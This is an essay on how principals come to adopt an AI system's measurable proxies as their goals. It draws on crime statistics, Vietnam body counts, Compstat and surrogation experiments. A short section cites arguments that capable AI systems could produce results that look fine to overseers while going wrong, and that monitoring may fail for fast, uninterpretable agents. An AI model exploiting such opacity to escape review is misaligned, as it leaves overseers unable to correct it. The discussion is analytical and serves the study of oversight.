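# How principals come to adopt an AI system's measurable results as their goal when real outcomes are hidden

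## What it means to adopt a proxy as a goal

People who hand work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually want some change in the world, but they usually judge the work by a number. A hospital wants its patients to recover and tracks how many return within a month. A school wants its pupils to learn and tracks test scores. These numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want, and large organisations could hardly function without them. Goal substitution occurs when a person who first used a proxy as evidence about the patients or pupils comes to want a good number itself, and counts it as success whatever has happened to them. Students of bureaucracy described this change long before AI. It interests AI researchers because a capable system can greatly improve a number while the people in charge see little else.

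In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent, and trouble arises because the two may want different things or know different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to a human principal and an AI agent. On LaCroix's definition, a problem can arise whenever the system's programmed objective departs from the principal's true objective, or whenever one side has information that the other lacks. The principal's true objective is the standard in both cases, and goal substitution changes that standard because the principal adopts the proxy as the goal.

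### Three officials and one figure

Suppose that a city wants less crime and lets an AI system direct its police. The system decides where patrols go and which calls officers answer first. The city is the principal, and its officials judge on its behalf. The outcome, meaning the state of the world that the principal originally wanted, is less crime. The proxy is reported crime, the only figure that reaches the officials. In the year before the system arrives, the city has 1,000 offences and residents report 500 of them. In the year after, it again has 1,000 offences and residents report 300. (All these numbers are invented.)

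Reports have fallen by 40%, from 500 to 300, but the number of offences is still 1,000. The share of offences that people report has dropped from 50% to 30%, perhaps because the system ranks minor calls so low that people stop ringing. The system need not have deceived anybody. But an official who sees only the number of reports cannot tell this year from one in which the share stayed at 50% and offences fell to 600.

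The number of crimes reported to the police can change sharply even when a survey finds no statistically significant change in the crime rate. The National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of American households about crimes against them, whether or not anyone told the police. Tapp and Coen (2025) use its results in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* to estimate that the police heard about 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property victimisations in 2024. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, expect no help, or think the matter private or trivial. The reported share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46% in 2023 to 24% in 2024, with no statistically significant change in the rate of the crime. Multiplying the estimated totals by those shares gives about 221,000 reported victimisations in 2023 and 132,000 in 2024, a fall of 40%. The reported share of robberies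 rose from 42% to 73%, again with no significant change in the rate, and the same calculation gives a rise of about half in reported robberies. These estimates are less precise than usual because only half of the 2024 sample answered the questionnaire on which they are based.

Three officials in the invented city see that reported crime has fallen to 300. Ames uses the figure every week and knows what it leaves out. She takes the drop as a reason to look further, and she would not be surprised to learn that there were 600 offences, or 900, or still 1,000. Boyd wants less crime as much as Ames does, but he believes that reports track crime, so he concludes in good faith that crime has fallen. Cole has come to mean few reports by "safety". She may once have reasoned as Boyd does, but she no longer considers the actual offences when she judges whether the year went well.

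The three might give the city council the same speech, but they would react differently to learning that reports fell and crime did not. Ames would withdraw any claim of success and ask how to instruct the system differently. Boyd would be upset but would then do the same, because he was satisfied only while he believed that crime had fallen. Cole would carry on, since the city hit its target and the target never included unreported offences. Only Cole has undergone goal substitution, because Boyd's mistake was a factual one that information can correct.

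Ames makes controlled use of a proxy by checking the figure and being ready to drop it. Accounting researchers use the related term "surrogation" when managers act as though a measure were the thing it measures. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses another, "value capture", when a simplified outside expression of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning.

The test assumes that the official accepts the news, but there can be honest grounds for doubting it. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that only about 49% of the people selected for the victim survey answered in 2024, against close to 90% in 1993, and that the published margins of error leave out any bias from the missing answers. An official who distrusts such a survey may be like Boyd, but with a reasonable argument. Self-interest can also look like goal substitution. A mayor facing re-election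 may celebrate the 300 in public and worry about the other 700 in private, without changing their own standard. It helps to look at what the person does when nobody is watching, such as whether they order a quiet check. An organisation is even harder to judge because it has no private opinions. Its standard shows in whom it promotes and what it funds, and a city could go on rewarding low reports even if every official in it privately resembled Ames.

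A case from Washington, D.C., which involves no AI system, shows how little an outsider can conclude from a bad figure alone. The Associated Press' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026) reports that the city's inspector general reviewed police data from 2015 through 2025 and found that the controls on crime reporting had broken down significantly. The inspector general's report linked classification errors to the 2013 dissolution of an independent review unit and did not indicate fraud. Two months earlier, the police had placed 13 officers on leave after an internal investigation into alleged manipulation. The interim chief insisted the same day that homicides, shootings and carjackings had fallen steadily since 2023 (Lybrand, *13 DC police officers placed on leave*, 2026). The city may therefore have had both an unreliable proxy and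 a real improvement.

These findings don't show whether any official there had come to care about the figure in place of safety. The mayor asked for the inspector general's review, and the department set up a new branch to check its data. Ames or Boyd would have done the same. But the federal government had already made accusations, and Cole too would order a review once people had stopped believing her number.

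### Why outcomes are hard to see

An outcome is opaque when the principal cannot observe it directly. Crime is opaque for several reasons, the most obvious being the cost of surveying the public to learn how much of it there was. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) uses 101,980 household interviews, but the sample represents the nation, so most cities would have to pay for a survey of their own. The 2025 estimates also did not appear until October 2026, and the final ones are due in 2027. An official who must decide in January whether to keep the AI system has little besides police reports to go on. The estimates also depend on how the questions are asked. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran an old and a redesigned questionnaire side by side; the old one produced an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimisations, and the new one 8.2 million.

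Delay also affects which work people choose. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, observes that street stops and drug arrests are easy to measure, that crime prevention is hard to measure, and that an investigation with no results yet looks to a supervisor just like idleness. In Eckhouse's formal model, an officer can shirk, do quick work with a certain result, or take on a long project that succeeds with probability *p*. The supervisor checks with probability *m* and imposes a penalty *z* on anyone without results. The expected penalty is *mz* for shirking, zero for quick work, and (1 − *p*)*mz* for the long project. Closer monitoring (a higher *m*) therefore discourages long projects as well as shirking, and can do so even when officers share the supervisor's aims. An AI system that its operators scored every month on visible results would presumably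 face the same incentives.

Crime also has many causes besides policing. Truman and Tapp estimate that the national rate of violent crime, excluding simple assault, fell by 25% in 2025. A city that switched on its AI system that January might well have seen crime fall whatever the system did. To credit the system, officials would need an estimate of what would have happened without it, which neither police reports nor a survey of victims provides. The two sources also differ on the size of the national fall. CBS News reported in *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* that aggravated assault fell by 31% in the survey and by 7.2% in the FBI's compilation of police data. Eckhouse adds that officers have a stronger incentive to alter the records when results lie partly outside their control.

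Offences are also spread over a whole city, so any one official can witness only a few, and some have no one to report them. CREST's *Bad data, worse predictions* gives drug offences as an example of crimes without a direct victim, and points out that police forces use their incomplete records to assist operational decisions. If the AI system takes its inputs from the same records that its principals use to judge it, both miss the same offences, and a neighbourhood where people have stopped calling the police appears to have little crime.

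Sometimes the principal can see everything but lacks the expertise to judge it. Few mayors, for example, could check the statistical model behind a patrol plan. In the discussion of *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes an extreme version in which videos of an AI system's results still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, because humans could not comprehend the facts needed to understand the fault. This is a conjecture about systems far more capable than a patrol planner.

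All of this applies to human agents too, but capable AI is likely to make it worse because the amount of work done can grow much faster than anyone's ability to review it. A police commander who moves forty patrols can explain each move in a meeting, but if an AI system redirects every car every few minutes, nobody will read the whole log, and there may be no reasons that a person could follow. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring, a conventional remedy for principal-agent problems, might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. LaCroix likewise proposes a scaling hypothesis, that information gaps widen as systems become more general and are deployed more broadly.

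Both arguments are structural, and neither author measures the gap. AI could also narrow it, for instance by reading every police report for signs of misclassification, which no city could afford to have people do. Only a principal who still wanted to know the real outcome would pay for such a check, so Ames would, but Cole would see no use for it.

### A considered change of mind

People are entitled to revise their goals. A council that set out to reduce the total number of offences might decide, after listening to residents, that it cares most about violence and would accept more shoplifting if it meant fewer stabbings. The council considered both goals when it chose, and its reason concerns what happens to residents. Cole made no such comparison, and her standard of success gradually shifted towards the figure she saw each month.

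One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the measure is no longer convenient. The council would still want less violence even if violence became harder to count than total offences. But if actual offences became as easy to count as reports, it is hard to see what reason Cole could give for preferring reports.

This works less well when the original goal was vague, as goals like "safety" tend to be. The word can mean few offences, few serious offences, or residents who feel able to walk home at night. Suppose Cole replies that safety always meant a city where people seldom need to call the police. That reading isn't absurd, and if nobody wrote down a definition in the first year, there is no document to check it against. Some evidence comes from whether she held this view before the figures came in or adopted it once somebody showed her that crime had not fallen. Another test is what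 she would have said if reports had risen. Police who win residents' trust can drive reports up, because people start to mention offences they used to keep to themselves. An official who would then point to the unchanged number of offences is choosing the definition to suit the result.

Sometimes these questions will have no clear answer, because the goal was never definite enough for anyone to say whether it changed. It also matters whose goal it was. LaCroix allows the people a system affects to count as principals, and on that view even an official's well-considered change of mind does not alter what the residents wanted.

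### The measure and its reader

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become a worse measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people try to use it for control.

Goodhart's law concerns the link between a number and the world, while goal substitution concerns the person reading the number, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people optimise for it too hard. In the invented city, the link weakens because the reporting share falls from 50% to 30%. Eckhouse studied how American cities used Compstat, a system that New York's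 police pioneered in 1994 to hold commanders to account for crime figures. Its use was associated with substantial data manipulation and no decrease in serious crime. This illustrates Goodhart's law well, but it does not show whether the police chiefs involved had stopped wanting less crime or were, like Boyd, misinformed.

Either can happen without the other. Ames can notice that a target has distorted her figure, say so, and look for a better one. Cole can adopt the figure as her goal even in a city where residents report exactly half of all offences every year. The figure is still an excellent guide to crime there, so Cole makes the same decisions as Ames would, and her change of goal does the city no harm until the reporting share starts to change.

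## Metric fixation before AI, 1940 to 2018

In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a change much like Cole's, although his officials grew attached to rules rather than numbers. In his essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957), he argued that an office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it demands strict devotion to regulations. The staff then come to treat the rules as absolutes and stop relating them to any purpose. This makes them slow to adapt to cases the rule-makers never imagined, so the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in those cases. Merton called the change "displacement of goals", because a rule that officials first followed as a means becomes an end in itself.

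He traced it to the strong feeling that discipline requires. An organisation instils more devotion to its rules than it needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load, and officials' attachment shifts from the organisation's aims to the details of the rules. Officials who expect a pension and promotion by seniority also have good reason to conform.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence, and the authorities ruled that his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted it. The naturalisation bureau said that treating the expedition's base as American soil would intrude on an international question. The ruling is weak evidence that anyone's goal had changed, because the officials gave a legal reason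 and may have regretted the result as much as Balchen did. Merton proposed a mechanism but did not try to measure what officials wanted.

In 1938, Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon reviewed ways of evaluating police, libraries, parks and other city services. They found quantitative measures mostly inappropriate, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Holding Accountability to Account*. Most services had several purposes that were hard to define and weigh against one another, and nobody could separate a department's effort and competence from the conditions it worked in.

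### Ridgway, Kerr and Campbell

V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on performance measurement described Merton's problem with numbers in place of rules. Ridgway considered quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" but objected to undue confidence in them, in a passage that Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* reproduces. The accounting professor James Martin summarises Ridgway's cases. A public employment agency judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they hurried, and very few applicants got jobs. A law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month, so near the end of the month they picked easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

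Ridgway also doubted that adding more measures would solve the problem. Someone with several targets must still judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A composite score fixes these trade-offs in advance by weighting each measure, but one that the Air Force used caused conflict between crews and lowered morale. His most quoted point, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, is that people are likely to read a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even if managers introduced it only for information. If he was right, a measure can begin to displace a goal before anyone attaches a reward to the measure.

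Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) turned attention to the people who design the rewards. Kerr observed that universities hope for good teaching but reward research. He also contrasted American soldiers in the Second World War, who could go home once they had won, with those in Vietnam, who went home at the end of a fixed tour however the war was going. He blamed managers' fascination with objective criteria and their focus on the most visible behaviour. But he also allowed for hypocrisy, since some managers who say they hope for B actually want the A they are getting. These managers have not undergone goal substitution, because they never held the goal they professed.

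The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) stated that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This rule is now called Campbell's law. Goodhart's law covers the damage to the indicator, and Campbell's law adds the damage to the process. Campbell wrote that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they stop showing how much pupils have learned and make the teaching worse. He also thought that the American practice of counting enemy bodies in Vietnam gave the military a new goal, having bodies to count, alongside or in place of older ones such as holding territory.

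### Counting the dead in Vietnam

The United States fought in Vietnam to preserve the government of South Vietnam against North Vietnam's army and a communist insurgency, the National Liberation Front or Viet Cong. Commanders could not follow progress on a map, as they can in a conventional war, because the government already held the contested territory in theory and the insurgents lived among the population. From 1967, American officials tried to measure control directly with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which *The War in Numbers*, a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, describes. The system sorted every hamlet into one of six categories, from A, where the government had essentially eliminated the insurgents, to VC, where the insurgents were in unambiguous control. In a category D hamlet, the insurgents had a significant presence at night, so an official who visited during the day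 could easily get the wrong impression. The officers who could influence the ratings also depended on them for their careers. Where the insurgents had complete control, the government might not recognise the place as a hamlet, so the worst cases could drop out of the total.

*The War in Numbers* (2024) observes that the Americans could most easily measure their own side's efforts, such as the number of fortified hamlets built. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved away from places where they were more likely to find insurgents and into waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly.

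Enemy deaths at least had some connection with winning. The American headquarters, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), could not launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so it put much of its hope in attrition. If the communists lost people faster than they could replace them, they might eventually give up. MACV therefore asked its units to count enemy bodies after each fight. To estimate permanent losses, it added 28 for every 100 known dead, and 35 by 1967, to cover wounded fighters who would later die or never fight again.

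MACV pressed commanders hard for high body counts, and an officer who reported a low one could miss promotion. Some commanders counted civilians who had died in the crossfire, and others made the numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he told callers on the radio he did not know his body count, they told him to invent one. He said he eventually gave them a figure such as 250 to get rid of them. According to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard Army brigadier general and professor dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard, who served two tours in Vietnam, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that he could replace the colonel.

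Short postings made the body count even more attractive. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that officers generally held field commands for six or twelve months, while building support for a government takes much longer. The body count was the one measure that a commander could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him. Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead in Operation Speedy Express but recovered 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. An Army inspector general estimated that the operation caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. Officials in charge of winning over the population were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. Ewell was later promoted to a higher command.

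MACV's estimates of enemy dead may have been fairly accurate overall despite the false reports. Askonas judges that they were off by no more than 15 or 20%. *The War in Numbers* also argues that the overall figures were probably not too high, because uncounted deaths from bombing, shelling and disease at least approximately balanced the invented ones. The two sources explain this differently. Askonas thinks assessments of bombing and artillery strikes were relatively careful, whereas *The War in Numbers* notes that troops could seldom inspect the target areas.

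Even an accurate count of enemy dead would not have made the strategy work, and it would have been poor evidence that South Vietnam's government was becoming more secure. As Askonas argues, American commanders badly underestimated how many deaths the communists would accept and how much they could limit their losses by declining to fight.

### McNamara and the four steps

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had made his name applying statistics to air operations in the Second World War, and he wanted briefings full of numbers. The social researcher Daniel Yankelovich coined the term "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech about marketing. He described the fallacy in four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought acceptable as far as it goes. They then disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what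 is hard to measure is not very important, and finally they say it does not exist.

At the second step, people lose information but may still want the same outcome. The third step is ambiguous. A commander who dismisses villagers' loyalty as unimportant may believe that it makes little difference to the war, which is a factual mistake like Boyd's. Or he may have stopped caring whether the government has any support so long as the count is high, which would make him like Cole. Yankelovich described a pattern he thought he saw, but he did not show that people who take the first step tend to take the others.

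McNamara fits the steps only in part. By one account, General Edward Lansdale told him in 1962 that his list of measures left out the feelings of rural Vietnamese, and McNamara erased the entry because Lansdale could not measure it. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he trusted to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. Yet by December he was admitting that the bureau was right, and *The War in Numbers* reports that he stopped pressing for figures that showed progress. Cole would not have changed her mind on such evidence. The episode also supports the use of measurement, since the statistics correctly showed the war going badly two months before McNamara accepted it.

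### What the officers knew

Kinnard retired as a brigadier general, became a political scientist, and in 1974 sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam, promising them anonymity. About 111 of them (64%) replied. According to MIT Technology Review, only 2% considered the body count a valid way to measure progress. That figure deserves some caution because it would amount to about two generals and does not appear in the longer account of the survey by Frank Jones of the US Army War College. Jones reports that 61% said the counts were "often inflated" and 55% called the kill ratio, another MACV measure, misleading.

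The generals' written comments suggest why the counting continued. One wrote that many commanders sent in false reports to keep their commands, and another shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies (*In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, History News Network). General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he did not know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot" (quoted by HistoryNet).

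Kinnard questioned the generals after American combat troops had left, when it was easier to disown the body count, so some of them may have believed in it at the time. But when the Army surveyed its officers in 1970, during the war, for a study of military professionalism, young combat officers said that nobody in the field believed the count.

Many officers in Vietnam seem to have realised perfectly well that their rules no longer served the purpose, whereas Merton thought that members of a bureaucracy seldom fully realise this because the rules mean too much to them. The officers still reported high numbers because their superiors asked for them and promoted those who supplied them. An organisation can therefore adopt a substitute goal even when its members privately know better. Better information about the war would not have fixed this by itself, because the officers already had it but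 could not act on it without damaging their careers.

The same thing happened with estimates of enemy strength. By mid-1967, even the lowest estimates intelligence analysts could defend added up to well over 400,000, but the official figure in the newspapers was 297,000. MACV's intelligence chief, Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a figure higher than the one the press was using. The analysts put forward estimates they believed were too low, and in October MACV removed part-time militias and political staff from the total, which fell to 235,852. Pressure to show a decline soon affected the figures for regular North Vietnamese troops as well. MACV listed 55,744 of them in the South on 31 January 1968, as the communists' Tet Offensive began. By July it admitted there had been 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that an honest figure in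 January might have made people take warnings of the attack more seriously.

The evidence that a number replaced the goal of winning the war is stronger for the promotion system than for General William Westmoreland, the commander of MACV. Askonas stresses that MACV took in more than 180 measures and that Westmoreland knew the limits of the body count. Askonas thinks the over-reliance was worst in the field, where the people who collected the count were also judged by it. Westmoreland also had a political motive for keeping estimates of enemy strength low, because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, but he may still have wanted to win the war.

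### New York's crime figures

New York police commanders faced similar pressure at Compstat meetings, where senior officers regularly questioned them about crime in their precincts. The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman later surveyed retired New York officers ranked captain or above. Nearly 500 replied, and more than 100 said they knew of ethically inappropriate changes to crime reports. Some described colleagues who searched online for low prices for stolen goods so they could record a serious theft as a minor one. The survey cannot show how many reports the police altered, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But an officer who looks for a lower price knows that the theft took place, so these officers resemble Schwarzkopf more than Cole.

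Crime in New York did fall. Franklin Zimring's *The City That Became Safe* (2011) compared police figures with independent records, including the health department's count of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars. These closely tracked the police figures, and homicides fell by about four fifths between 1990 and 2009. Manipulation on the scale the retired officers described could have exaggerated the decline, but it did not create it.

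How much Compstat contributed to the fall in crime is unclear. Crime also dropped in many American cities that managed their police differently, and Eckhouse's comparison across cities found no decrease in serious crime associated with Compstat. A New York commander could have correctly pointed to fewer murders and still have had little idea whether the weekly pressure over numbers had helped.

### Scott on legibility and Muller on metrics

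The political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) explains why large organisations need such numbers. A government that wants to tax land or raise an army rules thousands of villages, each with its own measures, names and customs. Local people understand these arrangements, but an official in the capital cannot use them to compare one village with another. So states introduced surnames, standard weights and land registers, which made society "legible", or easy for an outsider to read, count and compare. Scott grants that the same records support welfare and public health, but he objects that when a state enforces a simplified description, it changes what is being described.

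Scott gives the example of France's tax on doors and windows. Counting openings from the street was a simple way to estimate the size of a house. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott argues that the health of the rural population suffered for more than a century. The treasury could recover any lost revenue by charging more for each opening, and its accounts did not record darkness or bad air, so it had little reason to reconsider the tax.

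Officials like Cole combine distance with confidence that numbers can replace judgement. A tax collector who counts windows also works at a distance, but may know exactly what the count leaves out. The historian Jerry Muller examined such confidence in numbers in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), which defines metric fixation as the persistence of three beliefs despite their bad results in practice. The first is that it is possible and desirable to replace judgement based on experience with standardised numerical comparisons. The second is that publishing the numbers ensures that institutions carry out their purposes. The third is that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to their scores, whether in money or in reputation, as law school rankings do.

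A person could hold all three beliefs and still want the original outcome. A school inspector may trust test scores too much only because she cares about learning, and would be upset to find that the pupils had learned nothing. Metric fixation in Muller's sense can therefore lead to goal substitution, but is not the same thing. It makes substitution more likely because it removes the experienced people whose judgement might have contradicted the number. *Perversity in public service performance measurement* (2005) found that measurement can do harm in public services even when everyone means well, and that the wish for control outweighs the other reasons for measuring.

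Muller connects his work with Merton's. His *A Mertonian Toolkit* explains Merton's view that an institution may survive because it does things other than its declared task, and that it can serve some groups even while some of its effects undermine how it operates. On this view, a bad metric can last for years without anyone believing in it. Washington could learn little from the body count about whether it was winning the war, but superiors could use it as a simple way to rank their officers.

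### Where measurement improved outcomes

Muller gives hospitals as places where measurement has worked. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, and they tracked bloodstream infections. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of tube use to zero within three months. Muller attributes much of the success to staff receiving the figures as feedback on their own work, with no bonus or penalty attached. Part of the fall might have happened anyway. When English hospitals tried a similar programme, infections also declined in units that had not yet joined it.

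Measurement can also work when penalties are attached. In the early 2000s the English health service set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment and published the results, and managers feared losing their jobs if they missed the targets. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not apply the same pressure, and found that the targets shortened waits without apparent harm to other aspects of care. The same government's target for ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes worked less well. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) described ambulance services whose records showed an implausible number of arrivals just inside the limit.

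The two successful cases differed over rewards, but both measured something close to what people wanted. An infection itself harms the patient, and patients complain about long waits. Results arrived within weeks or months, and staff could influence them, which Ridley and Simon had found hard to establish for most city services. Hospitals could also check the manager's report against other evidence, such as a laboratory test or the patient's own account of the wait. A patrol commander in Vietnam had none of these advantages. He could count bodies but couldn't see whether a village would support the government after he left, and his tour would probably end before anyone found out.

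## Experiments on managers who confuse measure and goal, since 2012

Historians of Vietnam and of New York's police have to rely on what officers later said about their figures, but an experimenter can pay people for a measure, stop paying for it, and watch whether they still favour it. Since about 2012, accounting researchers have used such experiments to study surrogation, in which managers act as though a performance measure were the aim it represents. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term. It goes back to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who in 1975 gave the name "surrogates" to things that convey information about the state of something else. These papers usually call the aim a "strategy". It tends to be something broad, such as satisfying customers, and corresponds to the outcome in the police example.

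### How an experiment detects surrogation

Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* separates surrogation from two ways of gaming a measure, using the example of an IT help desk whose manager wants fast, reliable service and judges each technician by the number of tickets closed per shift. A technician can report open tickets as closed (reporting distortion) or pick the easy tickets and leave the difficult ones in the queue for weeks (operational distortion). Surrogation occurs if he comes to believe that closing a lot of tickets is the same thing as good service. He would probably pick the easy tickets then too, so his manager could not tell from the figures whether he was gaming the measure or believed in it.

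Experimenters test for surrogation, or treating a measure as the goal itself, by offering a choice between an option that scores better on the measure and one that better serves the goal. In an invented example, participants manage a hotel that aims to please its guests and measures this with a survey. One investment would raise the survey score by ten points but make guests no more likely to return. Another would raise it by four points and bring many more guests back. Participants who treat the score as partial evidence should choose the second. Choosing the first suggests surrogation only if they have nothing to gain from a high score. If their pay rises with the score, they may choose the first for the money, even if they understand what guests want. A convincing experiment therefore needs a stage in which favouring the measure earns participants nothing or even costs them money.

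### Pay, choice and the mere presence of a measure

In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, managers surrogated (treated a measure as if it were the strategy it was meant to track) most when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy, and less when it depended on several. The tendency did not disappear when the experimenters stopped rewarding the measure, or when favouring it would have cost participants money, so self-interest does not fully explain it.

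Using several measures may help because they can conflict. A hotel manager who sees the survey score rise while repeat bookings fall has to ask which better reflects the hotel's goal. Having to judge such trade-offs may keep that goal in mind, although Ridgway saw them as a drawback of using several measures.

Self-interest could explain more of the result in a later study of pay. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by choosing among nine treatments, all of which were within the acceptable range but could harm water quality. Every participant received $2.50. Half received a further $5 whatever they chose, and the rest received a bonus worth 20% of the plant's savings, paid in an experimental currency exchangeable for dollars.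 On a scale where higher numbers counted as more surrogation, the bonus group's average choice was 6.98 and the fixed-pay group's was 4.56, a gap of about one standard deviation.

The effect is large, but the bonus paid people directly for savings. A participant could have understood the risk to residents and still picked a cheap treatment to earn the bonus, which would be operational distortion rather than confusion of the measure with the goal. A later stage without the bonus might have separated the two, but the study didn't include one.

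Akinyele also varied the city council's character. Half of the participants read that the council was rigid and wanted the maximum permitted savings, whatever the consultant's warnings. The other half read that it was flexible and would consider the warnings. Participants noticed the difference, but their choices differed little, averaging 6.03 and 5.58, a gap that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.345). With only 40 people on each side, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The results for the rigid council are also harder to interpret, because participants who chose large savings may just have been doing what the council wanted.

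Managers who help choose a strategy seem less prone to surrogation. In a follow-up to their work on pay, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers found that selecting a strategy reduced surrogation, but that deliberating about it did not. The second result surprised them. Deliberation involves a lot of thought about what a strategy is for, which might be expected to help. They concluded that taking part in the choice appeared necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" seems too strong as a general claim, since paying managers on several measures had reduced surrogation in the earlier experiments.

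The practical advice from this research is less specific than the finding. In a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, Tayler and his doctoral student Michael Harris recommended involving the people who will carry out a strategy in formulating it, according to NC State ERM Initiative's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*. If the 2013 result holds, inviting those people to meetings will do little unless they also have a say in the decision.

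Managers can surrogate even when their pay does not depend on the measure, as Ridgway had suspected. *Surrogation*, an undated seminar paper on the roles of measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure alone led managers to surrogate, even with no pay attached to it. Similarly, in experiments that Paul Black and three colleagues published in 2022, managers favoured a measure even after learning that it would count no more than others towards their pay. If the result holds, a firm cannot prevent surrogation just by scrapping bonuses, although smaller bonuses may still reduce it.

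### Betting on chess positions

Jeremiah Bentley's 2019 experiment separates surrogation from gaming more clearly than Akinyele's does, because it includes a period after the pressure is gone. Strategic Finance describes it in detail. Bentley recruited experienced chess players and assigned each the role of employee or boss. The employees bet on whether white or black would win from a series of chess positions. With each position, they saw the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. A chess program's "engine score" also accounts for where the pieces stand, so it predicts the winner better.

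In one position, the engine score was 4.34 and the material count was 4, so the leading side was ahead because it had more pieces. In another, the engine score was 4.36 and the material count was 0, so the whole advantage came from where the pieces stood. Because the two leads were practically equal, a good player should have bet about the same amount on each. Bentley measured bias as the average bet on positions of the first type minus the average bet on positions of the second. Someone who bet an average of 8 on the first type and 5 on the second (invented figures) would have a bias of 3 towards the material count.

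Each employee bet on ten positions for themselves, then ten for a boss, then ten for themselves again. In the middle phase, the boss compared four employees' bets with the material counts and divided a bonus among them. The boss never saw the board, the engine score or the result of the game. All the employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only half had a boss who would read the explanations.

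Employees whose boss would not read their explanations became more biased towards the material count once the boss was judging them. This increase persisted afterwards, when they were betting for themselves. Employees whose boss would read their explanations bet much as they had before, both during and after the evaluation. Both groups wrote explanations, so writing them cannot explain the difference. Employees had to know that the boss would read their reasons for the bias not to grow.

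Strategic Finance interprets the lasting bias as a sign that employees had come to believe the material count reflected reality better than it did. Bentley suggested that people who have been acting against their own judgement may change that judgement to match their actions. The explanations helped most among people with a strong preference for consistency, which supports this idea. But a habit of looking at the material count first could produce the same bets, and ten positions may be too few for the habit to wear off.

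Either way, the players in the last phase still wanted to back the winner, so they resemble Boyd, who was mistaken about the facts. A player like Cole would no longer care who won, as long as she had backed the side with more pieces. The usual definition of surrogation covers both because both act as though the measure were the goal. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to show participants that the measure had improved but the outcome had not, then ask whether they still considered the result a success. Surrogation experiments are therefore good evidence that people overrate measures, but weaker evidence that they change their goals.

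### Attribute substitution

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation through attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay on the wider uses of the concept, gives the best-known example. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, as if they only had to split $1.10 into a large and a small part. But the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost five cents.

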